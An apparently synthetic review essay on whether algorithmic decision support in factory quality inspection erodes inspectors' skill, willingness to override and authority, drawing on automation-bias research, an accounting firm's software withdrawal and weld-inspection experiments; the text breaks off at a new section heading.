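# Does algorithmic decision support erode professional judgement and worker authority in industrial quality work?

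## What do inspectors and operators decide, and what does the algorithm take over?

Quality work in a factory means inspecting products, deciding what to do with the doubtful ones and adjusting the process that makes them. Machines have long done much of the repetitive measuring because they gauge a diameter or a weight faster and more accurately than people. Many manufacturers now also use algorithms that learn from past examples to score parts for likely defects, flag suspicious ones or recommend new machine settings. Such an algorithm counts as decision support when a person still makes the decision.

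*A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025) draws on two years of workshops and interviews with technology providers and manufacturers. It describes a risk that workers come to depend on the automation and gradually lose the ability to question its decisions or diagnose a fault. The paper also suggests that the same tools could widen workers' skills, but it is a position paper and measures neither effect. Which effect is more likely in a given plant depends a good deal on which parts of the work the algorithm takes over, and identifying those parts requires knowing the work.

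### One part on its way down the line

Ergonomists divide visual inspection into five steps: set up, present the item, search it, decide about what was found, and respond. In *How and Why We Need to Capture Tacit Knowledge in Manufacturing*, Johnson, Fletcher and colleagues (2019) studied 21 inspectors doing this work at two British aerospace plants, one that makes new components and one that checks components that have been in service for damage.

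When a new component arrives, the inspector first checks the spots where earlier parts had flaws that sent them to scrap, then examines the remaining surfaces in a fixed order, tilting the part under the lamp because some marks show only at certain angles. If there is a shallow dent near one edge, the inspector marks it and decides what type of defect it is, whether later machining will remove it, and whether the standard allows it. Based on these judgements, the inspector accepts the part or sends it to rework or scrap, a disposition these plants call sentencing. A reworked part comes back for another inspection because removing the dent may have spoiled the shape.

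Most of the difficulty in inspection lies in search and decision. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century* (2017), by See, Drury and colleagues, gives 20% to 30% as the typical error rate for complex inspection tasks, a figure that dates back to work from 1975. For the simplest accept-or-reject checks, the rate can be as low as one in a thousand. Inspectors miss defects much more often than they report ones that are not there. A defective part that an inspector accepts is called an escape, and it goes on to the next assembly stage or to the customer. A false alarm wastes a sound part, or at least someone's time. Search is less reliable than decision, so it is the obvious step to give to a machine, and the human share of the job then shifts towards the decision.

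A disposition deals with one part. If the same dent turns up on every tenth part, someone has to find the cause, such as a worn clamp, and correct the process. In plants where only one part in a million is bad, inspectors would find almost no defects, so operators monitor the process instead. Once the average of some measurement has shifted, more defects will follow, even if nobody has found one yet. An operator who responds by changing a temperature or a feed rate is making a decision that affects parts not yet made.

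### Where the written standard runs out

Much of this follows written rules. At the plant for new components, Johnson and colleagues classed 85% of the inspection steps as rule-following or conscious reasoning. The rest was practised skill, which people use without much thought and find hard to put into words. Skill made up a larger share of the search step, 30% at this plant and 50% at the maintenance plant. These percentages rest on 41 coded entries for one plant and 89 for the other, and the method depends on what people visibly do or can say about their work, so it may well undercount skill. For example, the known problem spots did not appear to be in any work standard, and the inspectors knew them from memory.

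It can be hard to define which surface marks count as flaws. The Association for Advancing Automation's *Understanding Flaw Inspection Applications* calls such inspection generally subjective because people differ in what they see as a flaw, one person's sensitivity can change over time, and some marks matter only in certain places on the part. Someone therefore has to use professional judgement to rule on a scratch that is neither clearly under nor clearly over the limit, and to know that a scratch on a hidden face is harmless while the same scratch on a sealing surface will cause a leak. The consequences of a mistake also differ greatly between a light switch and an aircraft engine part, and no table of permitted sizes fully accounts for that difference.

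Inspectors' judgement can also be unreliable. Johnson and colleagues cite older work in which unclear instructions lead inspectors to develop their own criteria, which may be wrong and can drift over time. An algorithm that narrows the room for judgement could therefore remove inconsistency, expertise, or some of each, and finding out which requires measurement.

### Three ways of dividing the task

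Engineers have been trying for decades to divide this work between people and machines. In 1983, Drury and a colleague tested an automated system for finding visual defects and concluded that neither unaided people nor full automation was effective. Jiang, Bingham and colleagues (2002), in *A visual inspection simulator for hybrid environments*, built a circuit-board task that could run in human, automated or hybrid mode, because designers needed guidelines on which functions to assign to people and which to machines. Three divisions are common now, referred to here as screening, scoring and advised settings.

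In screening, a machine examines every item and a person examines only those it flags, as in circuit-board factories. On the usual line, as Pfab and Rothering (2025) describe it in *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, a camera system checks the solder joints, unflagged boards move straight to the next process step, and an operator rechecks flagged boards at a manual station. Most flags are false. In the dataset they analysed, roughly 99 of every 100 flagged joints were sound. Some lines add a further human step. *Detecting Manufacturing Defects in PCBs via Data-Centric Machine Learning* (2023) uses data from a production line where one operator labels each flagged pin good or bad, and another then examines pins under a microscope and records either false scrap or an unrepairable fault.

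In scoring, the person still judges every item but also sees the algorithm's assessment. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, exactly replicated such a job at a Siemens electronics factory. Workers had 35 minutes to label 200 product images as faultless or defective. Next to each image, they saw a picture of a faultless product and a quality score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless).

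For process settings, the algorithm recommends a value, such as a temperature or speed, and the operator accepts it, changes it or leaves the machine as it is. *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems* (2022) describes plants with many different machines and few operators, where one model advises several operators and one operator may deal with several models in a shift. Part of the motive for such systems is to depend less on what particular operators know, since losing experienced staff can seriously threaten production. In the trade press, IIoT World's *How Much Should Factory AI Do on Its Own?* advises most manufacturers against fully autonomous AI in production and describes systems that suggest changes for human review.

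In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published the framework usually used to compare divisions of work between people and computers. They split a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own degree of automation. For selecting an action they used a scale of ten levels. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At level 7 it acts and then informs the person, at level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

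Screening operates at two levels of automation. A flagged board goes to an inspector with a suggestion, and the inspector decides, which is level 4. An unflagged board moves on without anyone being consulted, which is level 7 or 8, depending on whether anyone sees a record of it. Most boards never reach a human, so calling the whole arrangement human decision-making describes only the flagged ones. Scoring automates much of the analysis but leaves the choice of action near the bottom of the scale, although a score of 3 out of 100 is hard to read as anything other than a suggestion to reject. Advised settings are at level 4 if the operator types in the new value and at level 5 if one click applies it.

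The scale is better for describing systems than for predicting how people will use them. Jamieson and Skraaning, replying to the researcher David Kaber, agree with much of his criticism of the evidence behind such models, including that the models may not match how operators of complex systems behave. Two plants at level 4 can differ in time pressure, in who is blamed when a defect gets past inspection, and in how often the algorithm is right.

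### A thousand parts

Some invented numbers make the consequences of screening easier to see. A line makes 1,000 parts, of which 2% are defective. The algorithm catches 93% of the defective ones, close to the 92.9% that Senoner and colleagues report for the Siemens algorithm working alone, and it wrongly flags 3% of the good ones. On average the parts then fall out like this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
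|---|---|---|---|
| Defective | 18.6 (hits) | 1.4 (escapes) | 20 |
| Sound | 29.4 (false rejects) | 950.6 | 980 |
| Total | 48.0 | 952.0 | 1,000 |

Of the 48 parts that the algorithm flags for the inspector, about 61% (29.4) are false rejects, meaning sound parts flagged as defective. Most of the flags are wrong, even though the algorithm's error rates are respectable, because sound parts far outnumber defective ones. If the line improves until only 0.5% of parts are defective, and the algorithm stays the same, false rejects rise to about 87% of flagged parts. In their 1997 paper on how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common reason why people stop heeding a warning system, and they attribute the problem to designers who set the alarm threshold without considering how rare the condition is.

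An inspector who sees only flagged parts can never correct the 1.4 escapes, however skilled or alert. Under screening, the inspector can override the algorithm only by releasing a part it has flagged. This can save sound parts from scrap, but it can also add escapes and cannot prevent them. If the inspector wrongly clears one in ten of the real defects in the flagged pile, 1.9 more defective parts get through, which is more than the algorithm missed. Under scoring, the same inspector sees all 1,000 parts and can overrule the algorithm in both directions, but must look at 952 parts that it would have passed, nearly all of them sound.

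Factories have good reason to shrink the flagged pile further. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) notes that excessive false rejects reduce both production efficiency and operator confidence, but that filtering them too aggressively may let genuine defects through. Pfab and Rothering study a second algorithm that sits between the camera system and the operator and removes likely false calls. They propose, as a realistic shop-floor requirement, that it remove at least 40% of the false calls and let through at most 1% of the real defects. On the invented line, a filter that just met both targets would cut the inspector's pile from 48 parts to 36 and raise the escapes from 1.4 to about 1.6. That tradeoff looks good, but it means another 12 parts go uninspected by a person.

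One partial remedy is to show the inspector some of what the algorithm passed. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes this for silicon sensors in a particle detector at CERN, the European physics laboratory. The inspector receives the flagged images plus 10% of those the algorithm considered normal. The stated reason is partly that an inspector who saw only flagged images would tend to approve every flag and trust the algorithm. On the invented line, a 10% sample would add 95 parts to the pile for each batch of 1,000 and include a missed defect in about one batch in seven. Sampling therefore helps estimate how many defects the algorithm misses, and may keep the inspector searching, but it catches few of them.

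### Errors in using the aid

Those counts describe the algorithm, while the terms "misuse" and "disuse" describe what people do with it. Misuse is relying on an aid where it is wrong, and disuse is rejecting or ignoring it where it is right. Lee and See (2004) give an example of each in *Trust in Automation*. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

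Misuse produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, such as by scrapping a sound part because it was flagged. In an omission error, the person fails to act because the aid gave no signal, as when an inspector accepts a cracked part that scored 95 or an operator lets a process drift because no recommendation appeared. Both stem from automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for and evaluation of evidence. How far attention explains this tendency is a question for the experiments.

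The arrangement determines which of these errors a person can make. Under screening, an inspector cannot commit an omission error on a part that never reaches the bench. An escape of that kind is therefore not evidence of carelessness, though it could look that way to a customer who finds the inspector's stamp on the batch.

### Four outcomes

Four things can change for people who work this way: skill, willingness to override the aid, role clarity and authority. The direct test of skill is how well they do the task unaided. Willingness to override is how ready they are to reject the aid's output, whether or not they are right to do so. Role clarity is how well they know which decisions are theirs, what standard others judge them by and what they are accountable for. Authority is the power to decide, which may differ between the written procedure and the shop floor.

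All four can change in different directions, although people often group them under the word "deskilling". An inspector who has just cleared thirty false rejects in a row may override more readily than ever while getting worse at searching a part from scratch. A work instruction to confirm every flag unless the microscope proves it wrong makes the role very clear but removes most of the inspector's discretion. Oppermann and colleagues put role clarity and worker autonomy under a single principle, yet in that plant clarity would increase while autonomy decreased. An inspector may also keep the skill but have no time to use it because of the production target. A test without the aid would then show no loss of skill, even though nearly every disposition would still follow the algorithm.

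## How could relying on an algorithm wear down a skill?

Screening, scoring and advised settings all take some work away from a person who is still responsible for the result. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this could make the person worse at the work that remains. She was writing about process industries, where operators watched automatic controllers and took over when something went wrong. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave operators the tasks that nobody worked out how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult.

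Taking over from an automatic system also requires more skill than ordinary running, because something is already wrong with the process. Bainbridge gives the example of moving a plant to a new operating level. An experienced operator does it smoothly with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots the target and then swings above and below it. An operator who has only monitored for years may start overshooting again, and then cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the last correction was too large. She concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely require manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

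Bainbridge based this argument on a few earlier studies and did not measure any operator's decline. Whether unaided performance falls is a separate question, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls the best-known field result, from colonoscopy, contested. Her argument also includes several ways a skill could weaken. They are worth separating because each leads to different predictions, and a plant that addresses the wrong one will see little benefit.

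### Practice and feedback

The simplest explanation is lack of practice. People lose skills they do not use, and Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) note in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* that mentally demanding skills decay more than mainly physical ones. They add that a person can stop practising one part of a task while still doing the task. Under screening, for example, an inspector no longer searches whole parts but still judges marks all day. If lack of practice is the cause, the inspector should get worse at searching but not at judging marks. The explanation fails for searching if inspectors who have worked this way for years can still search a part as well as colleagues who never stopped.

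Practice without feedback may not be enough, though. Bainbridge held that people develop knowledge of a process only by using it and finding out how well it worked. An inspector who sees the algorithm's score before looking at the part may never form an independent judgement, so the inspector learns little from a later laboratory result beyond whether the score was right. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same aid and workload, but having one group record its own verdicts before seeing the score and later learn which were wrong. If both groups do equally well unaided after some months, missing feedback was not the problem. Missing feedback also may not explain a loss of skill in plants where inspectors seldom heard about their mistakes even before the algorithm arrived.

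### A different diet of parts

A reviewer of flagged parts sees an unusual sample. On the invented line described earlier, 2% of all parts are defective, but about 39% of the flagged ones are. The good parts that get flagged are unusual too, because each has a stain, a reflection or a borderline mark that set off the algorithm. The reviewer no longer sees the ordinary good parts from which inspectors learn what normal variation looks like. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about radiologists in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*. They suggest that if software reported all the normal images, radiologists' sense of when to call an image normal might shift, but they have no measurements of this.

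Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no judgements, separates two things that could change: discrimination (how well a person can tell defective parts from sound ones) and the criterion (how much evidence the person wants before calling a part defective). Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe many experiments in which observers search for rare targets. As targets become rarer, observers want more evidence before reporting one, and miss rates can rise from 10% to 30% or 40%. Most of this increase comes from the change in criterion, not from poorer discrimination.

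A pile rich in defects should push an inspector's criterion the other way, toward rejecting more parts. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists who read a set with many added cancers, without AI, caught a much larger share of them than the original screening assessments had, but also raised more false alarms. *The impact of image test bank construction on radiographic interpretation outcomes* (Hardy, Flintham and Snaith, 2016) found that radiographers detected 87.1% of abnormalities in an abnormality-rich set but 78.5% in one resembling their normal workload. An inspector who moves from the flagged pile back to the whole line might therefore reject too many good parts for a while. On a circuit-board line where 99 of every 100 flagged joints are sound, inspectors could instead get into the habit of clearing everything.

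In several of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues describe, people were more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they were told after each trial whether they had been right. So even if prompt feedback helps inspectors keep their knowledge, it could also lead them to miss more defects when defects are rare.

A shift in an inspector's criterion is not a loss of skill, because it can be reversed. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study using images of skin lesions, reports that the effects of prevalence and feedback persist into later judgements, but a few blocks of images are very different from a year on a production line. A better test would be to give an ordinary mix of parts to inspectors who have spent months on flagged ones, and let them readjust. If they could then tell good parts from defective ones as well as colleagues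 who had inspected all the parts, working on flagged parts would not have worn down their skill. For trainees, a plant could copy the design of *Chest X-ray evaluation training*, in which 103 medical students practised on sets with either 30% or 70% normal images and then took a test with 60% normal images.

### Losing touch with the process

Process operators can also lose track of what the plant is doing within a single shift. Bainbridge describes manual operators who came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the plant's current state. This let them make predictions and decisions they could use later, such as that an oven was running hot and would need turning down after the next batch. An operator who has been clicking through recommended settings may not have done this thinking when the recommendations stop. *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These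 Years* (Strauch, 2017) cites an experiment by Wickens and Kessel in which people controlling a system by hand detected its failures better than people monitoring an automated one.

This is not strictly skill erosion, because a skilled operator can work out the state of the process again. But the two would look the same in a test that began the moment the aid was switched off. If performance recovers within half an hour or so, the problem was awareness, but if it stays poor, the skill itself has probably weakened. If operators who have been taking advice notice a drifting temperature as quickly as manual operators from the first minute, they had not lost awareness of the process.

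### Skills that never form

Someone hired after the algorithm arrived may never develop the skill that earlier workers risk losing. Bainbridge worried that later generations would lack the skills that the first people to monitor automation had built over years of manual control. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls this failure to learn a skill never-skilling, and uses mis-skilling for cases where a person learns an aid's errors as if they were correct. For instance, a trainee might learn from a badly trained algorithm that a harmless reflection is a crack.

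Macnamara and colleagues propose testing whether novices are learning by training one group with the aid and another without it, then testing both groups without it. The aided group will probably do better during training, but that measures only how well the person and the aid perform together. If the aided trainees match the others in the unaided test, the worry about novices is wrong, at least for that aid. When they wrote in 2024, Macnamara and colleagues knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skills.

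### An accounting firm withdraws its software

Firms rarely switch off an aid that works, so these effects can stay hidden for years. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues described a firm that did in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), and returned to the case in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023). The firm, which they call AccComp, has nearly 1,000 employees, and its services include accounting for other companies. The researchers had gone there to ask about automation in general, but three experienced accountants told them in interviews that they were struggling to do work that software used to do for them.

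The work was accounting for fixed assets such as buildings, machinery and cars. These lose value over time, and a company records that depreciation in both its accounts and its tax reports, which follow different rules. If nobody adjusts for the differences, they build up and become hard to trace. The law gives little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mostly by doing it.

Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. Then the firm bought specialised software. The accountants entered each asset's purchase price and depreciation method, and the software calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences and produced reports laid out like the official tax form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask, and the vendor updated it whenever the law changed. One accountant with 15 years at the firm said that "you didn't have to think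 about anything at all".

AccComp withdrew the software in 2015, although it worked well, because managers wanted all accounting on one standard platform. The new platform had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants went back to spreadsheets. AccComp had made one accountant responsible for keeping up with the rules and passing them on to the others. That person disliked the decision to withdraw the software and soon left.

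Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been allocating the depreciation differences. The accountants had not realised that the old software did this, or that it had to be done at all. Staff also struggled to calculate and report depreciation by hand. When the head of the unit, who knew the subject well, asked where certain numbers in a tax report came from, an accountant could only answer that they came from the software's report.

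The vendor's consultants traced the missing differences and produced correct reports. Meanwhile the accountants opened old client records in an offline version of the software and worked backwards to see how it had calculated its figures. They studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, worked through example cases together and wrote their own instructions. Managers sent them on compulsory outside courses. By mid-2017 their skills were clearly improving, and the firm later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps again.

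The evidence consists of 25 interviews with 16 people, only four of whom had experienced the erosion themselves, and nobody tested their skill. The firm had used the software for over a decade according to the first paper, but for seven years according to the second. Some of the trouble may have come from the unfamiliar platform and the departure of the in-house expert. At least one accountant had never done this work without the software, so "never-skilling" describes her situation better than "erosion". But the change of platform does not explain why people with legal responsibility for clients' records did not know that an essential step existed.

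### How reliance fed on itself

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a diagram of feedback loops, which starts with the burden of a slow, complicated task. There were two ways to lighten that burden.

A worker can reduce the burden of a task in two ways. One is to do the work attentively, which builds skill and eventually makes the task easier. The paper divides attentive work into activity awareness (knowing what steps the task involves and following them, even when software carries them out), competence maintenance (keeping up with the rules) and output assessment (checking the result before it goes out). The other way is to rely on the software, which makes the task easier at once. Both are balancing loops, meaning that the burden triggers a response that reduces it.

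It also has a side effect. Since the software made no visible mistakes, the accountants came to assume that all was well, which is what the paper means by complacency. All three kinds of attention then declined:

- Activity awareness fell because the accountants stopped following how the software reached its figures, and they rarely opened its built-in explanations.
- Competence maintenance fell because the software would incorporate new rules anyway. One accountant recalled often tuning out during internal training.
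- Output assessment fell because the reports had always been right. The accountants submitted them without further examination, and one pasted the software's prepared text into replies to the tax office.

As workers paid less attention, their skill declined, which made the task harder to do without the software and gave them more reason to rely on it. This is a reinforcing loop, because relying on the software more reduces their attention further.

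Managers were part of a similar loop. Relying on the software freed time for other work, so the firm's performance improved. Managers saw these benefits and no drawbacks, so they had little reason to make staff maintain their skills. They required only one accountant to attend outside training, and nobody assessed the others' knowledge of fixed assets. Attention and skill then fell further.

The software's explanations seem to have made things worse. According to the paper, they mostly reassured the accountants that an explanation was there if they needed one, rather than helping them understand the calculations.

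The link in the diagram from falling skill to greater reliance is less secure than the others. Nobody did the task by hand while the software was running, so nobody felt it getting harder. Falling skill may have made the accountants rely on the software more, or they may have relied on it heavily from early on, and it is impossible to tell which from interviews held afterwards. A team that depended on a reliable aid for years, stopped checking its output and still did well without it would be evidence against the whole model.

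### Why nobody noticed

People usually discover that they have lost a skill by making mistakes, but the software prevented the accountants' mistakes. The tax authorities, which had routinely sent them questions, almost stopped doing so. The accountants were also still handling fixed assets, so they had no obvious reason to feel out of practice. Macnamara and colleagues expect surgeons and radiologists who use AI to miss their own loss of skill in the same way. People who keep doing a task with help may credit their own skill for the good results, and so not notice the rustiness they would expect if they had given the task up.

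Managers could see only what the accountants and the software achieved together. They did not fully understand how much of the work the software did, and the accountants could not tell them. When AccComp was planning the new platform, the accountants asked for certain features but could not list everything the old software had been doing.

### From tax forms to inspection

This all happened in an office, with software that did nearly the whole task and left people to check and submit the result. Some of the links should carry over to inspection better than others:

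| What declined | Where it should carry over | Where it is less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Activity awareness | Operators who accept recommended settings with one click | Inspectors who still search every part |
| Competence maintenance | Plants where the supplier updates the algorithm for new products and limits | Plants where inspectors help set the limits |
| Output assessment | Parts with good scores | Flags that inspectors often find to be false |

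The main difference is that the accounting software was hardly ever wrong. On the invented line most flags are false, so the inspector sees the algorithm make mistakes all day and is unlikely to trust its flags blindly. Trust in the parts it passes could still grow much as it did at AccComp, because nobody notices when a defective part leaves the plant. The management loop should work in almost the same way, since managers can easily see output per shift but not unaided skill.

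Lost skills would probably be harder to recover in a factory. The accountants could rebuild their knowledge from tax rules, a manual and old records, but much of what an inspector knows about searching a part is not written down. The aerospace inspectors, for example, relied on memory for the known problem spots.

### When the aid teaches

An algorithm can also build skill. Suppose an inspector approves a casting and the algorithm then marks a hairline crack beside a bolt hole. The inspector looks again, sees the crack and checks bolt holes more carefully from then on. Without the algorithm, the inspector might never have heard about the crack, or might have heard about it weeks later from a customer.

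The nearest evidence comes from a training exercise rather than an inspection aid. In *Improving Abnormality Detection on Chest Radiography Using Game-Like Reinforcement Mechanics*, 60 volunteers worked through a module of X-rays in about 20 minutes. Those with no previous training went from 59.1% correct in the training phase to 64.9% in the test, while those with training stayed at about 76%. Such a short exercise cannot show lasting skill, but the pattern fits what educational psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes this as guidance that helps people who lack a mental framework for a problem and can hinder them once they have one. The same guidance could therefore help an inspector with one material and hinder them with another, since someone with twenty years on machined steel may be close to a beginner with carbon fibre.

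The other hope is that an algorithm will free people for harder judgements. One of the eight experts interviewed by Huseynova (2024), in *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace*, recommended letting the AI take the easy cases and saving human effort for the hard ones. Another expected better tools to cause more deskilling, because people would practise less. These are opinions, but the accounting case offers some support for the second. One AccComp accountant said that time saved by automation could go into understanding the subject better, but the time this software saved went into other tasks. Bainbridge also argues that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. The saved time helps only if the inspector spends it on the difficult parts and finds out which judgements were right.

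Inspectors are most likely to learn from an algorithm when they judge the part before seeing its verdict, when someone establishes which of the two was right, and when they are still learning that kind of part. Their skill is more likely to erode when they see the verdict first, the algorithm is rarely wrong, higher production targets use up the time saved, and nobody ever inspects without it. The same algorithm could have either effect, and a plant could find out which by showing one group of inspectors the verdict before they decide and a similar group the verdict afterwards, then testing both groups without the algorithm a year later.

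## Do inspectors catch the algorithm's mistakes?

An inspector can accept a wrong verdict on the first day with a new aid, whereas skills take months or years to erode. Most experiments last an hour or two and measure only how often people notice that the aid is wrong. They show how much protection a plant gets from having a person check the algorithm's work, which is often the reason for keeping that person. A poor result is not evidence of skill erosion, because the studies are too short for participants to lose a skill.

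### Seven errors in a weld report

The experiment closest to industrial inspection comes from non-destructive testing (NDT), which examines a component for hidden flaws without damaging it. In *Human Factors in Non-Destructive Testing (NDT)*, Bertović (2016) studied how people check eddy-current data from welds in canisters for spent nuclear fuel. In this test, a coil induces small currents in the metal, and a flaw disturbs them. The resulting image shows possible flaws, called indications, as patches of pixels. When software evaluates these images, it lists each indication's position and size, and an inspector checks the list and signs the report.

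The participants were 70 NDT trainees who had never evaluated such data. After half an hour of training, each received seven images containing 36 indications of real defects, along with completed reports that the experimenter had prepared but presented as the software's output. The reports contained seven planted errors: three missing indications, two wrong sizes, and two false alarms. Half the trainees read that the software's results were "almost always correct", and the other half that they were "not always correct".

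Bertović excluded two people who had changed almost every size, which left 68. On average they accepted 1.75 of the three misses, 0.97 of the two sizing errors and 1.07 of the two false alarms. In total they accepted an average of 3.8 of the seven errors, slightly more than half, and everyone accepted at least one.

The checking still did some good, as a comparison of the reports before and after shows:

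| | Software's report | After checking (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real indications detected | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Share of detected indications sized correctly | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| Indications missed | 3 | 2.06 |
| Sizing errors | 2 | 4.82 |
| False alarms | 2 | 1.47 |

The trainees found some of the missing indications and removed some of the false alarms, but they made the sizes considerably less accurate. On average, they corrected about one of the two wrong sizes and introduced nearly four new errors. About 71% of them changed at least one correct size. Inspectors use size to judge whether a flaw is critical, so it matters for the disposition.

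Misuse and disuse often occurred in the same person. Of the 68 trainees, 41 accepted two or more of the software's errors and also changed at least one correct entry to a wrong one. If both behaviours came from a general level of trust in the software, the trainees who accepted the most errors should have changed the fewest correct entries. Bertović found almost no correlation between the two (r = −0.09).

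She doubts that distrust caused the wrong sizes. Trainees had to count pixels that touched side by side but not those that touched only at a corner, and each indication had its own threshold, which a spreadsheet calculated. Someone who typed a number into the wrong cell would get a wrong size without meaning to overrule the software. The corrected report is equally wrong either way, but if such slips are the cause, a plant would need better measuring procedures rather than more confidence in the software.

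### Who checked, and who noticed early

Screen recordings of 44 trainees show that all of them opened every image, but only 57% zoomed in on every indication and only 38.6% measured every one, although the instructions required both. Those who accepted two or three of the misses had zoomed in less than those who accepted one or none, by about one and a half standard deviations. Trainees who accepted more wrong entries had also zoomed in less, but had measured about as many indications as the others, so some of them may have measured a wrong entry and left it in the report anyway.

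Telling people that the software was reliable made no difference to how they rated it afterwards or to their overall performance. But this is weak evidence that reputation doesn't matter, because the two descriptions of the software were not very different, and everyone encountered its first error by the tenth indication, so they could soon judge it for themselves.

Trainees who detected an error among the first seven indications accepted 2.86 of the seven errors on average, while those who detected their first one later accepted 4.12. An early mistake seems to make people more careful, but part of the gap results from how the trainees were grouped, because anyone who detects their first error late has usually accepted an earlier one already. Careful checkers will also tend to find errors sooner and more often. The order of the images was random, so comparing trainees by when the first error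 appeared, rather than when they noticed it, would have been a cleaner test.

The most serious gap is that no control group examined the images without the software's report, so there is no way to know how many of the three missing indications the trainees would have missed on their own. Bertović left this group out because earlier studies in other fields had shown that aids cause such errors. The planted errors also affected 18% of the entries, and the welds contained far more defects than usual. People would have less reason to keep checking an aid that is rarely wrong.

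Experienced inspectors might have done better than trainees, particularly at sizing. But in research on professional pilots by Mosier and colleagues, which Bertović cites, the more experienced pilots were less likely to notice problems their aid had failed to report.

Another experiment in the same dissertation allows a rough comparison with checking a person's work. In it, 55 people checked a report containing 13 errors, supposedly written by another inspector. They reduced the numbers of misses and false alarms, left the number of sizing errors unchanged, and did no worse when told that the inspector was very experienced. Most rated their own work above the inspector's. But the report was so poor that they had plenty of reason to check it, so the experiment does not show whether people trust software more than colleagues.

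### People, machines and both together

Unlike the weld experiment, research on hybrid inspection has compared people working alone with people working with a machine. According to See and colleagues, Hou, Lin and Drury found in 1993 that people, sensors and computers combined typically performed better than any one of them. In *A comparison between manual and hybrid methods in parts inspection*, Mital, Govindaraju and Subramani (1998) found that a hybrid method took much less time than manual inspection and produced fewer errors, though they warned that a plant would need to weigh the cost.

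The group behind the circuit-board simulator described earlier later compared three ways of dividing inspection work between people and computers (Jiang, Gramopadhye and colleagues, 2003, *Evaluation of best system performance*). In the first, people did the whole inspection. In the second, a computer searched and a person decided. In the third, which gave the best results, the person and the computer shared both the searching and the deciding. People apparently still contribute to the search, which challenges the common idea that a plant should give that task to the machine because people are bad at it, and keep people only for the decision.

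Jiang and colleagues also varied how readily the system reported defects, and the "risky" version was the most accurate. In signal detection theory, a risky observer is usually one who reports a target on slight evidence. The result would make sense if people found it easier to reject a false alarm than to find a defect the system had not reported. The weld trainees showed little sign of this. They accepted 58% of the misses and 54% of the false alarms, but the comparison is crude because the whole task contained only five such errors.

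A hybrid system of inspector and algorithm can outperform either one alone even when the inspector misses most of the algorithm's mistakes. Suppose an algorithm catches 93 of 100 defects and an inspector working alone would catch 75. If the inspector finds three of the seven defects the algorithm missed, they catch 96 together, but the inspector has still missed four of the algorithm's seven mistakes. The hybrid studies are therefore good evidence for using both a person and an algorithm, but much weaker evidence that the person is an effective safeguard against the algorithm's mistakes.

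### The attention explanation

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed the best-known explanation of these failures in 2010. Researchers had mostly studied complacency in people who monitor automatic systems, and automation bias in people who receive recommendations. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People have limited attention and several demands on it, so they give less to whatever the machine seems to be handling well.

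*Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019) describes eye-tracking work in which operators who missed automation failures had looked less at the part of the screen that showed them. Moving that part to the centre of the screen did not solve the problem, so people can evidently have a display in front of them without attending to it. The paper also describes an experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues in which people with several tasks were most complacent when the automation's reliability was high and constant. Reliability made no difference when monitoring was the only task.

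An inspector with other work to do may reasonably spend little time checking an aid that is right 99 times in 100. Calling this complacency implies a standard for how much checking the job requires, and that standard should depend on how serious the consequences are when a defect gets past inspection.

The weld trainees had only one task, so nothing obvious competed for their attention. But checking an indication took several steps, and they had been told that the study was about time as well as quality, so each further check competed with finishing quickly. The attention account explains well why people who zoomed in less accepted more misses, but it is less convincing for anyone who measured an indication and still accepted the wrong entry. Bertović mentions that Manzey and colleagues found people who had looked at contradictory information without taking it in, which is still a failure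 of attention. They also found people who had taken it in but discounted it in favour of the aid, which looks more like deference.

A flight simulation by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, which Bertović also describes, did include a control group. Participants who were not pilots monitored the aircraft's systems with or without a decision aid. Those without the aid detected 97% of the events, and those with it detected 59%. Of the aided participants, 65% followed a wrong recommendation even though other information contradicted it. The difference in detection shows that the aid itself can cause people to miss events, at least among beginners in a laboratory.

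### What radiologists missed when the software was silent

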